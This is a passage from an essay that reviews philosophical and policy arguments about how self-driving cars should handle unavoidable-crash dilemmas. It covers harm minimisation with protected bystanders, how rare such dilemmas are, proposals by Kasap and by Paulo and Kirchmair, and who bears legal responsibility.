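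Bracanović's second argument is aimed at utilitarians. They usually oppose killing the hospital visitor because people would become afraid of hospitals, and he thinks people would similarly become afraid of streets where any car might sacrifice them. He says this isn't an empirical claim about how people would react. He also concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives than no setting. For the sake of argument, he supposes that cars without settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and that settings would prevent the other 20%.

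With almost 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, that 20% would be nearly 8,000 people, which is a very large number of deaths to accept in order to avoid a moral wrong. The real number is probably much lower, because few deaths seem to involve a choice between victims. But the rarer these choices are, the less reason people have to fear a mandatory setting, so the rarity that makes his proposal look less harmful also weakens his case against the alternative.

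A car without an ethics setting isn't neutral either. If it always brakes in its lane, it hits whoever is there when it can't stop in time, and its designers know this. Bracanović could reply that nobody ranked one victim below another. That difference is real and may matter to the victim's family, but it matters less to the families of five people who die because the car wasn't programmed to weigh hitting one person instead.

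Another argument against giving cars ethics of their own doesn't depend on what victims are owed. Lawmakers and courts, not individual drivers, have already settled many moral questions about driving, such as whether to speed or leave the scene of a crash. On this view, cars should obey the law, follow their owners' preferences where the law allows a choice, and choose at random in rare dilemmas.

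Even a car's position in its lane affects who gets hurt, which undermines the assumption that the law leaves only fairly harmless choices open. Choosing at random in a dilemma is also a programmed setting, and often a harmful one. If a car must hit either one person or five, a coin toss means it will hit three on average.

### How rare dilemma cases are

Julian De Freitas and others have argued that dilemma cases are too rare and contrived to guide engineering. In Caradisiac, David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, called them a myth.

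Nobody knows how often dilemma cases occur, but a rough calculation shows the scale. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the American death rate in 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death every 84 million miles. If one death in a hundred resulted from a dilemma case, there would be one such death every 8.4 billion miles. By September 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), about 3% of that distance.

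Waymo also reports that over those miles its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about one fewer every 320,000 miles. At that rate, its cars would avoid about 26,000 injury crashes for each fatal dilemma. An engineer would almost certainly save more people by spending a month on how the car detects cyclists than on how it handles these dilemmas.

False alarms strengthen the argument. If the software mistakenly detected a dilemma once every 100 million miles, it would raise 84 false alarms for every real dilemma. In each false alarm, the car might swerve toward somebody for no reason. A special module for dilemmas could therefore do more harm than good, even if it resolved every real dilemma perfectly.

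This is less of a problem for a planner like the one from Munich, which compares risks all the time and would be useful even if dilemmas never happened. Rarity also doesn't justify ignoring dilemmas at design time. If one in a hundred of the 39,254 road deaths in 2024 involved a dilemma, that would be almost 400 people in a year. A committee can spend a few weeks considering such cases without adding any code to the car.

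### Harm minimisation with protected bystanders

Between a plain braking rule and an unrestricted check, there are several proposals that let the car compare outcomes within limits. Hübner and White arrive at theirs by criticising Gogoll and Müller's second argument for a mandatory setting. Nobody knows where they will be in a future crash, so Gogoll and Müller think a self-interested person should assume an equal chance of being in each position. With $N$ positions and a harm of $h_i$ in position $i$, that person's expected harm is

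$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

This is smallest when the total harm is smallest, so everyone should want cars that minimise harm.

Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would justify the "survival lottery", Harris's 1975 thought experiment. Everyone gets a number. When at least two patients need organs and no donor is available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Each person would be more likely to be saved than killed by the scheme, yet most people find it unacceptable.

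They conclude that a car may minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash but must not draw in anyone else. It may not hit a pedestrian on the pavement to save its passengers, or drive into a roadside café, however many lives this would save.

The difficulty is deciding who is involved. Hübner and White offer two definitions and deliberately don't choose between them. Under the first, anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no action is uninvolved. Under the second, people are uninvolved if they could fairly expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the risks of traffic. The definitions lead to different results for a motorcyclist in the next lane, who is safe unless the car swerves but has chosen to ride in traffic. Under the first, the car may not hit her, while under the second it may count her like anyone else on the road.

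Another problem with the first definition is that "no action" has no clear meaning for a car. On a bend, a car that stopped steering would leave the road and might hit the people in the café. Engineers would have to define a default, presumably following the lane while braking, and that default would determine who counts as uninvolved.

Under this proposal, designers fix the default, the definition and the ban beforehand. The car works out who each permitted action would hurt and picks the least harmful one. Hübner and White don't say who should pay when somebody is hurt. A fixed ban would at least make some cases simple, since a car that hit a person on the pavement to spare its passengers would have broken it.

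### Kasap's hybrid

Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, also combines consequentialism and deontology, but wants flexible machine-learning algorithms to apply them to each crash. The algorithms would follow priorities that the law fixes in a mandatory setting. Cars would have to put minimising overall damage first, avoid discriminating by characteristics such as sex, wealth, age or race, and make life-and-death decisions explainable.

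Kasap wants regulators to act before self-driving cars are widespread, because cars that favour their occupants could otherwise gain a competitive advantage and become the norm. This extends Gogoll and Müller's worry about individual buyers to the whole market.

The two halves of the proposal are hard to reconcile. Kasap starts from the premise that algorithms are predictable, so people can determine in advance how a car will respond to an unavoidable crash. But the more flexible the learned part is, the less predictable the car's response becomes. Explanations might help people review a decision afterwards, but people can't use them to predict it.

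### Paulo and Kirchmair's method, and the case for braking

Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, is mainly about how a society should choose its rules. Hölzer's review explains their method, in which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. If the result is unclear, they use human rights to decide.

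Surveys and moral theories differ on whether a self-driving car should consider age when choosing whom to save in a crash. The Moral Machine survey found a strong preference for saving the young, but in a smaller study by Bigman and Gray, 61.1% of participants chose equal treatment when given that option. Kantians forbid any distinction by personal features, while utilitarians might favour people with more years ahead of them. On one view, the right to equality settles the matter, so cars should ignore age.

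Hölzer is sympathetic but finds several gaps. The method doesn't specify how to balance preferences against theories. Human rights may only repeat what some of the theories already imply, and they can exclude a bad policy without picking the best one. He also thinks the book misreads a statistic. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's study still preferred to save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer finds in the study's supplementary data that 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. If he is right, the book loses much of the evidence for the finding its authors call perhaps their most important.

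Paulo and Kirchmair recommend rules such as reducing risk, putting humans first, ignoring personal characteristics, saving the greatest number, respecting traffic law, and limiting active interference. Legislators would set all of these rules, and the car would estimate the risks and count the people. Hölzer says current systems can't always do this accurately.

Hölzer argues that braking by default satisfies these rules best, at least until cars can manage the uncertainty of a swerve. This is convincing for most of the rules, but if five people are in the lane and one is beside it, braking may not save the greatest number, and he doesn't really resolve that conflict. His default also suits manufacturers, since it is easier to build and defend in court than a check. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate and says it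 doesn't necessarily reflect the company's views.

### Who answers for the result

A car can't pay damages or go to prison, so people have to answer for what it does. If passengers could choose their own settings, one who chose to be protected at everyone else's expense would share the blame for the result. If the law required a particular setting, the manufacturer could say it had complied, and moral responsibility would shift toward the legislators. Paulo and Kirchmair openly accept this shift because they think the public has to decide whom cars should save.

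Neither arrangement settles whom an injured cyclist should sue. If the car simply braked, her lawyer would probably ask whether it should have detected her sooner. If it compared outcomes, the lawyer might also have to show that it underestimated her risk, for example at 0.02 instead of 0.2. Proving that would require the car's records, access to its software and an expert who understands both, all of which the manufacturer has.

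Kasap therefore wants the burden of proof reconsidered for people harmed under a mandatory setting. Legislators could also use no-fault insurance, which would pay the cyclist without anyone having to prove a mistake. But she would then have less reason to go to court, where a judge could make the company explain its numbers.
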